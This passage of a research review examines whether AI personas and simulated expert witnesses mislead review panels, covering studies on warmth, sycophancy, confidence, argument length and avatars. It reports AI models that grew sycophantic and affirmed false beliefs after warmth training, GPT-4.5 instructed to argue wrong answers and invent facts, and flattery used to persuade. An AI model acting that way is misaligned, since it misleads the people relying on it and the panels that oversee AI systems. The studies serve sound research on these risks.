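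Another problem is that the analysis adjusted for people's trust in chatbots and for how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot. People reported both after seeing the warm or neutral answers. If warmth influenced those reports, the adjustment could distort the estimate in either direction.

Warmth did not significantly reduce accuracy, even on the questions that the chatbot got wrong. The two results are compatible because each question had three wrong options, and someone who would have chosen a different wrong option scores no worse by choosing the chatbot's.

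Warmth also had no detectable effect on whether people checked the answers. Checking seemed to depend on the person, since 82 participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none. A panel would probably include both kinds of people.

Familiarity with AI did not consistently protect people. In this experiment, people who rated themselves as more familiar with terms such as "hallucination" and "token" did better when the chatbot was wrong. But in the flood experiment, people who scored higher on a similar scale were more likely to side with the assistant against the experts.

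The researchers suggest that the results on warmth conflict because warmth matters more when people are uncertain, and because a wrong decision in the flood case would have had no consequences for the participants. That is plausible, though chance could also explain the difference. An AI review involves both kinds of question. Members have to find out what a test measured, which has a right answer, and then judge whether the result is good enough.

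### Personality, flattery and quiet agreement

Eder and colleagues ran a larger test of the effect of an assistant's manner. Participants rated the extroverted assistant as warmer than the introverted one (3.4 versus 3.0 out of 5) and exchanged slightly more messages with it. But both assistants moved opinions by the same amount, about 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

Matching the assistant's personality to the participant's had no significant effect on how far opinions moved, and introverts trusted the introverted assistant less than extroverts did. This slightly eases the worry that a sponsor could sway panel members by giving each one a persona with a similar temperament.

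Whether the assistant agreed with participants mattered more than its personality, but mainly for how persuasive they rated it. Participants rated an assistant as more persuasive when it shared their opinion, but they changed their opinions more after talking to one that disagreed, partly because people who already agree with an assistant have less room to move towards its view.

*The Decision to Verify* cites a 2025 experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though its guidance was objectively worse. People may trust an adviser without following its advice, but the result is a reason not to dismiss the effect of personality altogether.

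Flattery can backfire when it is obvious. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), 224 people discussed self-driving cars with an AI that was either complimentary or neutral in tone, and that either adapted to their opinions or kept a balanced position. People found the AI less authentic and trusted it less when it both complimented them and adapted to their opinions, but found it more authentic and trusted it more when it adapted in a neutral tone. Panel members may therefore be quicker to suspect an effusive expert than one that calmly comes to agree with them.

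An AI's agreement can also change what people believe about themselves. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy, AI models' tendency to agree with or flatter users. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI over eight rounds. Those who talked to a sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They also trusted that version more and rated the quality of its answers about 9% higher.

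In a companion experiment with 804 people and invented conflicts, the researchers made the AI sound either human-like or machine-like, and the effect of sycophancy held in both styles. The sycophantic AI's advice differed in content as well as tone. It endorsed what the user had done, and in the live conversations it was less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

### When warmth changes the answers

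In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether training a model to be warmer makes its answers worse. They used five models: GPT-4o, two Llama models, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B. They collected 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and told GPT-4o to make each one warmer without changing its meaning or accuracy. They then trained each model on the rewritten responses and compared it with its original version.

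The original models answered 4% to 35% of the questions incorrectly, depending on the task. After warmth training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical knowledge, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia.

The errors could be subtle. In one example from *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, the University of Oxford's summary of the research, the researchers asked whether Hitler had escaped to Argentina. The original model answered that he killed himself in Berlin. The warm version suggested exploring the mystery together, and wrote that many people believe he escaped and that declassified American documents support the idea.

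Warm models did even worse when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Their error rate on such questions was 11 percentage points higher than the original models', and Ibrahim and colleagues report that they were about 40% more likely to affirm a false belief. Some of this is ordinary inaccuracy, since the warm models also made more mistakes when the user stated no belief. The study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), estimates the gap without a stated belief at 7.6 points, so the false belief itself added about 3.4 points.

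### Ten to thirty points, or seven?

The published paper gives two very different figures for the overall rise in error rates. The abstract reports 10 to 30 percentage points, while the main statistical model gives an average of 7.43 points for plain questions, which include no personal details or stated beliefs.

The preprint's appendix helps explain the difference. For each model, it lists the change in accuracy under 18 conditions, which differ in what users reveal about themselves and whether they state a false belief. Averaged over the four tasks, the losses range from 0.25 points, for the smaller Llama model on plain questions, to 27.5 points, for Qwen-32B when the user is sad and states a false belief. Only about a third of the losses reach ten points, and nearly all of those come from Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B. Mistral-Small is the only model that lost more than ten points on plain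 questions.

The range in the abstract fairly describes the worse cases, but the average is a better guide to ordinary questions. GPT-4o lost about four points on plain questions.

The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness, but panel members have little reason to tell an expert witness that they are sad. They are more likely to express respect for the witness's knowledge, which narrowed the gap to 5.2 points. Telling the model that the stakes were high made almost no difference.

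### Was warmth the cause?

Any additional training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). Depending on the condition, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so additional training alone evidently did not cause the warm models' extra errors. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced their average rise in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

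Refusals might explain a little of the rise. The researchers left refusals out of most of their calculations, and the preprint shows that the larger Llama model declined 633 medical questions before warmth training and only 50 afterwards. If the original model declined questions it would have got wrong, its measured accuracy is too high. This cannot explain the main result, because Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B declined few medical questions in either version and lost the most accuracy. Readiness to answer could be a separate problem for a panel, because a good expert witness sometimes has to say that the evidence does not settle a question.

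The warm models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smaller Llama model on general knowledge. A sponsor could therefore make a persona friendlier, run the usual tests, and honestly report that its abilities had not changed.

Many sponsors would probably write "be warm and friendly" in the model's instructions, which is far easier than retraining it. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this too and found smaller and less consistent losses in accuracy than with retraining. According to the preprint, warm instructions raised the larger Llama model's accuracy on plain questions from 78% to 83%. They lowered Qwen-32B's from 83% to 79%, and from 79% to 69% when the user stated a false belief. Instructions alone can therefore reduce accuracy, but the effect depends heavily on the model. All five models date from 2024 and are much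 weaker than those a sponsor could use at the end of 2026, so the losses may be different in newer models.

### What this means for a live persona

How much each problem matters to a panel depends on the kind of simulated expert it has. In a scripted video, warmth can affect only the listener. The flood experiment and Eder and colleagues' results suggest that this effect is small, although neither study used a face or a voice. In Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' medical experiment, a warm synthetic voice made no detectable difference to diagnoses.

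With a live persona, the content can change too. In the invented Brussels example, the weak evaluation left out homes with medical equipment. Suppose a member says, "I assume they tested homes with ventilators." A persona that has become too agreeable might confirm this, and the member would then be judging a stronger evaluation than the developer carried out. Nobody has tested this case. A persona that answers only from the evaluation report might make fewer mistakes than models answering general questions from memory.

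This kind of error could also hurt the sponsor. A sycophantic persona supports whatever the person already believes, so a suspicious member might hear that the system is worse than it is. Members who chat with the persona privately could come away with different accounts of the same test.

The choice of persona could still favor the sponsor's interests. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study preferred the AI that told them they were right, so the persona that test audiences like best could also be the one that agrees with them most.

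## Do confidence, fluency and length pass for expertise?

Confidence, fluency and length do pass for expertise, up to a point. Jurors rate an expert lower for sounding nervous, and listeners think less of a scientist when the recording is poor, but an expert gains nothing extra by sounding extremely sure. With AI advisers, the amount of argument seems to matter more than confidence or sound quality, and it changes people's answers as well as their ratings of the adviser.

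Confidence, fluency and length affect whether a speaker seems to know the subject, while warmth mostly affects whether they seem to mean well. In some of the mock trials, verdicts correlated with how knowledgeable an expert seemed but not with how likeable they were. Traits that make speakers seem more knowledgeable than they are might therefore mislead a panel more than warmth does.

### The nervous expert and the loud one

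Cramer, Brodsky and DeCoster (2009), in *Expert Witness Confidence and Juror Personality*, used the murder case from the likeability experiments to test the effect of confidence. They trained two male actors to play the psychologist at three levels of confidence and showed each of 299 students one video. The least confident expert had a quivering voice, corrected himself and asked the lawyer to repeat questions. The moderately confident one spoke steadily at a medium pace and said he was "reasonably certain". The most confident one spoke loudly and fast, leaned forward and said he was "certain".

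Students found the moderate expert the most credible. The loud one came second, and the nervous one was well behind both. The order stayed the same when the researchers left the confidence items out of the credibility score.

The study is good evidence that visible nerves reduce an expert's credibility, but weaker evidence that too much confidence does. Students did not rate the loud expert as significantly more confident than the calm one (p = 0.297), so the top two versions differed more in pushiness than in apparent confidence. They rated the loud expert as less likeable and less trustworthy, but their ratings of the two experts' knowledge did not differ significantly.

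It is less clear whether an expert's nervousness changes a decision. The students also rated, from 1 to 10, how likely they were to recommend death. Those who found the expert knowledgeable and trustworthy gave higher likelihoods, and their ratings of the expert's confidence and likeability added no predictive power. This analysis has the same weakness as the earlier correlations between ratings and sentences. Cramer and colleagues did not report whether the three performances led to different recommendations.

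A human critic speaking to a panel for the first time may show half the listed signs of nervousness, and the panel may mistake stage fright for doubt, a problem that a synthetic voice does not have.

### Hedges and hesitations

Research on how witnesses speak began with real trials. In *The Power of Language*, Conley, O'Barr and Lind (1978) studied more than 150 hours of recordings from the criminal trials in one North Carolina court in the summer of 1974. They identified a "powerless" style full of hedges ("I think", "sort of"), hesitations ("uh", "well"), polite forms, rising intonation and overused intensifiers such as "definitely". Poor and less educated witnesses used it most, and women used it more than men. Educated professionals and expert witnesses tended towards the plainer "powerful" style. For example, a witness asked how long she had waited for an ambulance would say "Twenty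 minutes" in the powerful style and "it seems like it was about, uh, twenty minutes" in the powerless one.

Erickson, Lind, Johnson and O'Barr published an experiment on the two styles in the same year. According to Cramer and colleagues' summary of O'Barr's work, mock jurors rated powerful speakers of both sexes as more convincing, truthful, competent, intelligent and trustworthy. A stiff, pedantic style full of technical terms did worse than ordinary formal speech.

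*The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations On Impression Formation* (1987) tested hedges and hesitations separately in a simulated trial. Speakers who used few of either seemed the most authoritative and attractive. Hedges and hesitations also affected listeners' judgments of the defendant's guilt, a measure closer to a verdict than most of the ratings in this literature. However, in *The Effects of Powerful and Powerless Speech Styles and Speaker Expertise*, the influence of hesitations on listeners' attitudes to the message varied with the speaker's expertise, so results for ordinary witnesses may not carry over to experts.

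Hedges can affect the content of testimony as well as its style. An "uh" adds nothing to the content, but "about twenty minutes" is a weaker claim than "twenty minutes" and may be more accurate. In an AI review, "The system misses 3% of emergencies" sounds more expert than "it misses about 3%, though it could be as many as 6%", but the second version gives the panel more information. A sponsor who edits a script to sound authoritative could remove the margin of error along with the hesitations, perhaps without noticing.

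### When jargon helps

The elaboration likelihood model predicts that these surface cues matter most when listeners cannot follow the content. The experiment about an expert's fee, described in the first section, supported this. Its predecessor, *Complex Scientific Testimony* (Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, 1996), used credentials as the cue. It showed 54 adults from the Princeton area a one-hour video of a trial in which a worker blamed his cancer on PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals.

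The worker's expert gave equivalent evidence either in plain language or in jargon. He had either prestigious degrees and 45 articles on cancer, or degrees from obscure colleges and far fewer publications. The company's expert always used jargon and had excellent credentials. After the video, each juror voted and estimated the probability that PCBs had caused the illness.

| Worker's expert | Voted for the worker | Average estimate that PCBs were the cause |
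|---|---|---|
| Jargon, strong credentials | 91% | 96% |
| Jargon, modest credentials | 64% | 49% |
| Plain language, strong credentials | 64% | 53% |
| Plain language, modest credentials | 83% | 70% |

Strong credentials raised the estimate by 47 points when the expert used jargon. When he spoke plainly, the estimate was somewhat lower for the better-qualified expert, though that difference could be due to chance. The model predicts this pattern.

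The votes are weaker evidence than they look. Each group had only 12 to 16 members, so a few people account for the gap between 91% and 64%. Recalculating from those numbers gives a p-value of about 0.18, compared with the published 0.001. The probability estimates are better evidence for the finding because they show a much clearer interaction between credentials and jargon.

The table also shows that the expert with strong credentials was far more convincing in jargon than in plain language, which the model did not predict. Cooper and colleagues suggest that impressive credentials and impressive-sounding language may work together, or that jurors expect a distinguished scientist to be hard to understand and react badly when he isn't. Neither explanation accounts for the results in all four groups. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that the clearest expert is always the most convincing.

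People who cannot follow an argument can reasonably trust the better-qualified speaker, since credentials are some evidence of competence. Cooper and colleagues point out that a smile or eye contact would be a much less logical basis for accepting a claim about cancer, but they did not test whether jurors would rely on such cues. A simulated expert has no degrees, so if a sponsor calls it "Doctor", the title is part of the simulation rather than evidence of competence.

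### Bad microphones

Processing fluency is how easily a person takes something in. People tend to treat that ease as a sign that the material is true or good, and may not notice that it came from the print, the sound or the wording. Audio quality is a convenient way to test this because a bad recording does not change what the speaker said.

Newman and Schwarz (2018), in *Good Sound, Good Research*, played people the same recordings of scientists with good or poor sound quality. The first experiment used short clips of two conference talks, one on physics and one on engineering. USC Today reports that 97 people took part, each hearing one talk clearly and the other badly. The second experiment used radio interviews. In both, poor sound lowered people's opinion of the research as well as the researcher. Schwarz told Scientific American that people who heard the poor recordings also assumed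 the research was less important.

Bild and colleagues (2021) extended the finding to witnesses, whom people rated less favorably when the audio was poor. Another team ran a similar test with everyday speech, such as job interviews and insurance claims. According to Michigan Public (2025), hundreds of people each heard one recording, either clear or tinny, and those who heard the tinny version judged the speaker less favorably.

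Fluency may not fully explain the effect. A listener who misses words takes in less of the content, and someone might reasonably take a careless recording as a sign of a careless speaker. These experiments also measured only the effect of style, so they do not show whether poor sound makes people worse at telling good research from bad, or whether it would change a vote.

The findings seem to conflict with the success of Cooper and colleagues' professor, whose jargon was hard to follow. Perhaps people interpret difficulty according to its apparent source. They may take a distinguished scientist's long words as a sign of depth, but not static on the line. Nobody seems to have tested both kinds of difficulty together.

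Sound quality could give a sponsor an advantage over an outside critic before a panel. The sponsor can generate a persona's voice without echo or background noise, while the critic may join by video call from a noisy room at home.

### Long answers and persuasive explanations

Written text can seem expert because it is long. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that longer explanations made people more confident in an AI model's answers, even though the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Length is a classic peripheral cue. It may once have been fairly useful for judging human writers, because writing a long, coherent explanation took some knowledge, but a language model can produce one as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one.

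Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether an AI's explanations improve people's decisions. They asked 320 people to judge, from a short table of facts, whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. One group got no explanation, while the others read one from the AI in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each person made 20 judgments and learned after each one whether it was correct.

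People followed the AI more often when it explained its predictions, and the increase was statistically significant for the neutral explanations, but their accuracy did not improve. An unplanned analysis may explain why: people who saw only the prediction showed some ability to tell when the AI was wrong, while those who also saw an explanation followed more of its predictions, including the wrong ones. The effects were modest, and each of the eight groups had 40 people.

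The experiment separates the effect of having an explanation from the effect of persuasive wording. Explanations in all three styles were similar in length and reading difficulty. More persuasive wording did not increase reliance further, and the most extreme version, which used exaggerated and manipulative language, seemed to convince people less than the neutral one. The explanations drew on the same facts about each person that participants could already see in the table, so people apparently responded to being given reasons, even ones that contained little new evidence.

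### Persuasion by facts

In the petition study described earlier, Hackenburg and colleagues measured what people did after talking to an AI. In a separate study with about 77,000 participants, published in *Science* in 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested what makes such conversations persuasive. A main driver was information density, the number of factual claims the AI packed into its messages. But making the AI more persuasive tended to make its claims less accurate.

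This fits the conspiracy study, whose participants said facts and evidence had changed their minds. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because a claim persuades by looking like a fact, and the listener usually cannot check it on the spot.

Density also makes errors harder to catch. Suppose three of a persona's 30 claims are false and a panel has time to check three, picked at random. The panel has about a 28% chance of finding at least one false claim. If the persona had made only six claims, three of them false, that chance would be 95%. An honest sponsor could also cause this problem by asking for a thorough briefing.

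### An assistant that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether people notice bad advice by using an adviser that never gave good advice. They asked people 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than a scale model of the Earth of the same size. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

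In the first three experiments, the adviser was the AI model GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. On the first four questions, it was always right, always wrong or, in the first two experiments, right half the time. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Participants knew only that the adviser might not always be correct. Some learned the right answer after each conversation, while others received no feedback.

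| Share who switched to the AI's answer on the fifth question | AI had been right four times | Right twice | Wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |

Participants in the first two experiments had been unsure of the fifth question, so many of them might have switched answers anyway. The researchers estimated that about 40% in the first experiment would have done so by chance. The AI had a harder task in the third experiment, because participants had answered the fifth question correctly, were 95% confident on average, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. The difference between 38% and 48% in the last row could be due to chance.

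With feedback, people learned to discount a bad adviser, but in the first experiment an adviser that had made four errors still persuaded 61% of them. Without feedback, the adviser's record had no detectable effect on whether people followed it on the last question.

People were somewhat aware of the problem. In the second experiment, those with the worst assistant thought it had been wrong more often than those with the best assistant thought theirs had (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they still followed it. Jones and colleagues found that trust in the AI mostly started high and fell when feedback exposed mistakes.

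A panel reviewing an AI system gets very little feedback of this kind, because nobody can tell its members after each answer whether the persona was right about how a brownout system behaves in a real emergency. In that respect the members are closer to the participants who received no feedback, though a panel has days to compare sources and the participants' conversations lasted little more than a minute on average.

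A good record can lead people to accept a false answer. In the first experiment, an assistant that had been right four times persuaded 96% of people when it then argued for a false answer, although this group had only 24 people. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and gave everyone feedback, 90% of people followed an AI that had been right every time, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. A persona that answers several easy questions correctly might therefore gain unearned trust on a question that nobody can check.

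The situation was artificial. Most participants in the first three experiments were psychology students with nothing at stake, and few real sponsors would order a persona to lie. The results show that people can fail to detect a bad adviser, but not how often a panel would encounter one.

### Argument or charm?

If a simulated expert sways people, it may therefore do so because it supplies a lot of argument, and its manner may matter little.

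Several randomized comparisons support this. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, some participants saw only the AI's answer in one line, with no reasons. On the fifth question, 17% of them adopted the wrong answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. In the flood-barrier experiment, warm and neutral assistants that made the same arguments changed the minds of equal shares of participants. Marusich and colleagues found that adding an explanation increased reliance, but adding rhetoric to the explanation did not increase it further.

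The comparison with human advisers supports the same conclusion. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 won agreement 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. Its typical message was about four times as long as theirs, and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for the humans. But GPT-5 also differed from them in many other ways, including knowledge of the subject, so its advantage cannot be attributed to quantity alone.

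Jones and colleagues found some evidence that flattery was associated with successful persuasion when the AI disagreed with a participant. If the AI flattered the participant in its first message, the odds that the participant ended up agreeing were about 2.5 times as high, after adjusting for how the participant had opened the conversation. Using mathematics or general principles did not stand out as a successful tactic, and more back-and-forth did not make the AI more persuasive.

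However, the flattery was not randomly assigned, so the AI may have flattered people who already seemed receptive. Flattery was also not necessary for persuasion. On the same set of questions, GPT-5 was very persuasive even though it used flattery in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5. Another courtesy, acknowledging the other person's view with a phrase like "that's a common thought", was associated with failure to persuade.

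The amount of argument seems to be the more important influence, because the evidence for it comes mainly from experiments that assigned it at random. A conversation provides company as well as reasons, so comparing it with a one-line message cannot completely separate their effects. The written explanations come closer to isolating the effect of reasons, and they had a real but small effect.

### When more argument is a distortion

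A panel is supposed to respond to reasons. An extra argument changes the content c, so its influence is not a style effect. The argument becomes a problem when it moves judgment further than its evidence justifies. As suggested earlier for plain language, one can test whether the extra material increases the quality effect.

Arguing for an answer in conversation can make an AI more persuasive whether it is right or wrong, but much more so when it is right. Jones and colleagues' third experiment compared people who received no feedback and disagreed with the AI, over the first four questions. When the AI only stated its answer, 25% accepted a right answer and 32% a wrong one. When it argued its case, 81% accepted a right answer and 48% a wrong one.

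The participants had felt fairly sure of their answers to those questions, and confidence affects how much an AI gains by arguing for the truth. Pooling all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that for people who were 90% confident, an AI arguing for the truth was about 17 percentage points more successful than one arguing for a falsehood. For people who were 50% confident, the advantage was about one point. People who know a good deal about a subject can catch a bad argument, but to people who don't, it may sound the same as a good one. Confidence is only a rough guide to knowledge, though, and half of these confident people had been wrong. Panel members hearing their first technical evaluation are probably closer to the unsure group, at least early in the learning phase.

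A large number of findings can also mislead through double counting. In the invented Brussels example, the weak evaluation rests on 200 cases that the developer chose. A persona could draw ten accurate findings from them, such as the average time to restore power and the results for each district. Suppose a member starts at even odds and feels that each finding multiplies the odds that the system is safe by 1.5. Ten independent findings would raise the odds to about 58 to 1, a probability of 98%. But if the findings mostly repeat what the same 200 cases show, together they may be worth little more than one finding, which gives odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60%. A member can make this mistake without doing any arithmetic, simply by coming away with the feeling that there was a lot of evidence.

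Leaving out facts can do the same harm without false statements or repetition. The weak evaluation excluded homes with medical equipment, and a long, accurate account of the other homes would leave members with a favorable view and little reason to ask about the homes left out. The fault is in the content, and a curt persona could commit it as easily as a charming one, so making the persona less likeable would not correct it. Asking the same sponsor for a longer explanation would not correct it either.

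## Can people judge a speaker by face and voice, real or synthetic?

Watching an expert's face and listening for a change of tone barely helps a panel member tell whether a human expert has left something out. In hundreds of experiments, people told lies from truths about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. These cues should help even less with a simulated expert, because the sponsor chooses the face and voice and can give the same steady gaze to a sound evaluation and a poor one. Viewers mostly react to a synthetic face by trusting the speaker a little less, but this doesn't help them judge the evidence.

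### What US courts expect jurors to see

US law treats demeanor, a witness's visible and audible behavior, as a guide to credibility. Simon-Kerr (2020), in *Unmasking Demeanor*, traces this view from the Confrontation Clause, which gives criminal defendants the right to face the witnesses against them, to immigration law and the rules of civil procedure. Under the law of evidence, jurors need to see a witness's whole face, which became a problem when courts began requiring masks during the COVID-19 pandemic.

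Judges pass this view on to jurors. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) quotes model instructions from one group of federal courts, which tell jurors to consider a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand" and "manner of testifying". Georgia's standard instructions even let jurors treat a defendant's demeanor as evidence of criminal intent. Brennan-Marquez and Simon-Kerr (2025) object that this invites a jury to convict people for seeming like lawbreakers. They also report that judges usually approve when asked whether jurors may use demeanor.

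Psychologists have doubted the value of demeanor for decades. According to *The changing science on memory and demeanor*, an article for trial judges, judges have done almost nothing in response, except on eyewitness identification.

### What 54% is worth

Bond and DePaulo combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people without training or special equipment judged whether strangers were lying. The participants correctly classified 61% of truths and 47% of lies. They did better on truths because people tend to believe what they are told.

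The average listener's judgment that a statement is a lie is weak evidence that it is one. This listener calls 47% of lies and 39% of truths lies. If one statement in ten is a lie, the listener's judgment raises the probability that a given statement is a lie from 10% to about 12%.

Seeing the speaker helped very little. People were right 50.5% of the time when they watched a silent video, 53.0% when they only heard the speaker, and 54.0% when they both saw and heard the speaker. In experiments that compared the two directly, people who read a transcript did not do significantly worse than people who watched and listened. Police officers, judges and psychiatrists were no better than other people at judging the same statements.

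The face can also mislead. Viewers of silent video judged 54% of speakers truthful when the speakers had no particular reason to want to be believed, but 47% when they did. These figures come from different studies, so other differences may have contributed. An honest critic with a lot at stake might therefore look less honest than one with less at stake.

Bond and DePaulo argue that people have some skill at detecting lies. Relative to how much people's scores vary, the average ability is larger than about 60% of the effects that social psychologists study. This is a fair argument that the ability exists, but a panel member relying on it to decide whether to believe one particular expert would do only slightly better than chance.

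### Why watching fails

Liars usually feel more nervous than honest people, but they do not look it. They make eye contact much as truth-tellers do, and they move less. In *Unraveling the Misconception About Deception and Nervous Behavior*, Vrij and Fisher (2020) suggest that liars work at appearing honest and that the mental effort of lying reduces their movements. They also describe a survey in 58 countries in which 64% of people said that liars avoid eye contact.

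In one experiment, some ferry passengers were smuggling an object and others were not. The smugglers felt more nervous than the innocent passengers but looked calmer, and observers who looked for signs of nervousness were right only 39% of the time.

*I Told You So!* cites a review of 158 possible signs of lying, which found that nearly 75% of them had no relation to lying. People's words are a better guide than their face or voice, because liars tend to give fewer details and contradict themselves more.

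Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, advises interviewers to ignore a speaker's manner. Honest people can easily seem dishonest, as some autistic people do, and confident, friendly speakers can lie. Levine recommends that interviewers investigate first, then ask questions whose answers they can check. This is an opinion essay, but it fits the results for transcripts. In the invented Brussels example, a member who already knows that some homes depend on medical equipment can ask whether the developer tested any, a question that watching the expert's eyes would not prompt.

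These experiments mostly tested how well people judge honesty, often from short personal stories. But the experts in an AI review may sincerely believe in a flawed evaluation, and demeanor may be even less useful for judging them because they are not lying. A human expert's hesitation may still reflect real doubt, but research on lying cannot show how often it does.

People strongly associate seeming incompetent with lying. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a set of four meta-analyses, reports a correlation of 0.59. A nervous critic may therefore seem less honest as well as less knowledgeable.

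### When software replaces the face

If viewers learned much from a face, replacing it with a cartoon should make them worse at spotting lies. *Through the Looking-Glass* (Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch, 2026) tested this prediction with 2,000 people in the US. Each watched six clips of about 40 seconds, in which speakers described someone they knew. Three descriptions were true and three were false.

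The researchers showed each clip in one of three forms: the original recording, a version with smoothed skin, better lighting and a virtual background, or an animated avatar that resembled the speaker. They made the altered versions with ordinary Microsoft Teams features. Each participant saw only one form in the first study and two clips of every form in the second, which ran at the same time.

| | Original | Retouched | Avatar |
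|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments, one form only | 52.3% | 51.1% | 54.1% |
| Correct judgments, mixed forms | 54.1% | 52.2% | 53.4% |
| Trust (0–100), one form only | 51 | 50 | 49 |
| Trust (0–100), mixed forms | 50 | 48 | 42 |
| Confidence in own judgment (0–100), one form only | 56 | 57 | 55 |
| Confidence in own judgment (0–100), mixed forms | 57 | 56 | 53 |

Neither alteration significantly changed viewers' accuracy or how often they believed the speaker. Viewers trusted avatars somewhat less than real faces, especially when they saw both. The eight-point drop in trust in the mixed study equals about a third of a point on participants' five-point scale. Viewers were also less sure of their judgments of avatars, but only in the mixed study.

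The accuracy result is less informative than it sounds, because viewers of the original videos did only two to four points better than chance. The researchers say their studies could reliably detect changes of three to five points, so an avatar could have eliminated that advantage without producing a significant result.

The bonus payments also show little sign of a large group of gifted lie detectors. The researchers paid an extra $2 to anyone who judged at least five of the six clips correctly, and 289 of the 2,000 participants earned it. If every participant had a 53% chance of being right on each clip, about 280 would be expected to earn the bonus.

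The avatars changed what people said they relied on. After the last clip, 42% of those who had seen an original video mentioned the speaker's gaze, compared with 17% of those who had seen an avatar. Avatar viewers were more likely to mention tone of voice (42% versus 20%) and fluency (52% versus 33%). Relying on the voice made some sense, because the avatars still had the speakers' real voices. But the sponsor of a fully synthetic expert chooses both the face and the voice, so members who shift from one to the other are still relying on a trait the sponsor chose. Avatar viewers also focused more on whether the story was consistent, which is a better habit because it concerns content.

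A panel that hears a developer's avatar and then a human critic by video call is in much the same position as participants in the mixed study. The panel would probably trust the avatar a little less, which would hurt the developer. This would also distort the panel's judgment, because it would happen regardless of the quality of the evidence.

### Why a chosen manner carries no information

A speaker's trait can help a listener judge the evidence only if it occurs more often when the evidence is sound than when it is not. As an invented example, suppose human experts are calm 60% of the time when their evidence is sound and 50% of the time when it is not. A calm manner then multiplies the odds that the evidence is sound by 60/50, or 1.2, so a member who initially thought the evidence was 50% likely to be sound should raise that to about 55%.

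A sponsor can make its persona calm every time, so both figures become 100%, the ratio is 1, and the member should stay at 50%. A member who responds to the persona as if it were a person will still move to 55%. If sponsors with weak evidence work harder on delivery than others, a polished manner is a bad sign, and the member should move below 50%.

Even after rehearsal and coaching by lawyers, a human expert can lose composure under a hard question, whereas a persona does so only if its design allows it.

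Research on lying raises a more serious objection. If human demeanor reveals so little about whether someone is lying, a panel loses almost nothing by giving it up. This weakens any claim that human witnesses are safer because members can read them. But personas are still a problem, because people rely on demeanor whether or not it is informative, and a sponsor can exploit that habit more consistently with a persona than a human witness can.

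### Could a rule tie manner to reliability?

The argument depends on the sponsor being free to choose the persona's manner, so a rule restricting that choice could in principle make manner informative. Suppose a rule requires a live persona to sound firm when it has good grounds for an answer and tentative when it does not. An auditor then asks it 200 questions with known answers. The persona answers 100 in each tone, and gets 90 of the firm answers and 60 of the tentative ones right.

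Overall, 75% of the persona's answers are right, but 90% of those given in a firm tone are right. The firm tone is three times as common among right answers (90 of 150) as among wrong ones (10 of 50), so hearing it triples the odds that an answer is right. By comparison, when an average listener decides that a human speaker is lying, the odds of a lie rise by a factor of only 1.2. A persona that followed such a rule could therefore be easier to read than a human speaker.

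There is some evidence that wording can help people judge whether an AI's answer is right. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people overconfident in an AI's answers. When they rewrote the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence, people became better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

The main difficulty for a panel is that the rule works only for questions like those the auditor asked. Much of what a panel has to judge has no established answer to check against, and a sponsor could improve its persona's record by steering the audit towards easy questions. The panel also can't tell from tone what the developer left out of its tests.

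Someone would have to judge how strong the evaluation is before choosing the tone of a scripted video, and that judgment is much of the panel's job. If an auditor has measured reliability, it would be simpler to tell members that, for example, 90 of 100 similar answers were right, since listeners may disagree about how certain a voice sounds. Matching tone to reliability could stop a persona from sounding surer than its record justifies, but members still could not judge the whole evaluation by the persona's manner.

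### Why the avatar experiments disagree

Synthetic speakers look ineffective in some experiments and rather persuasive in others, partly because researchers have compared them with different things and measured different outcomes.

| Comparison | People | View of the speaker | Belief, intention or choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic avatar with cartoon avatar | 491 | Realistic avatar trusted more | Not measured |
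| Real man with his digital double | 211 | Double seen as less responsible | Weaker intention to be screened |
| Scientist with chatbot, same text | 1,059 | Scientist trusted more | Not measured |
| Human with AI presenter | 996 | Human trusted more | False belief fell equally |
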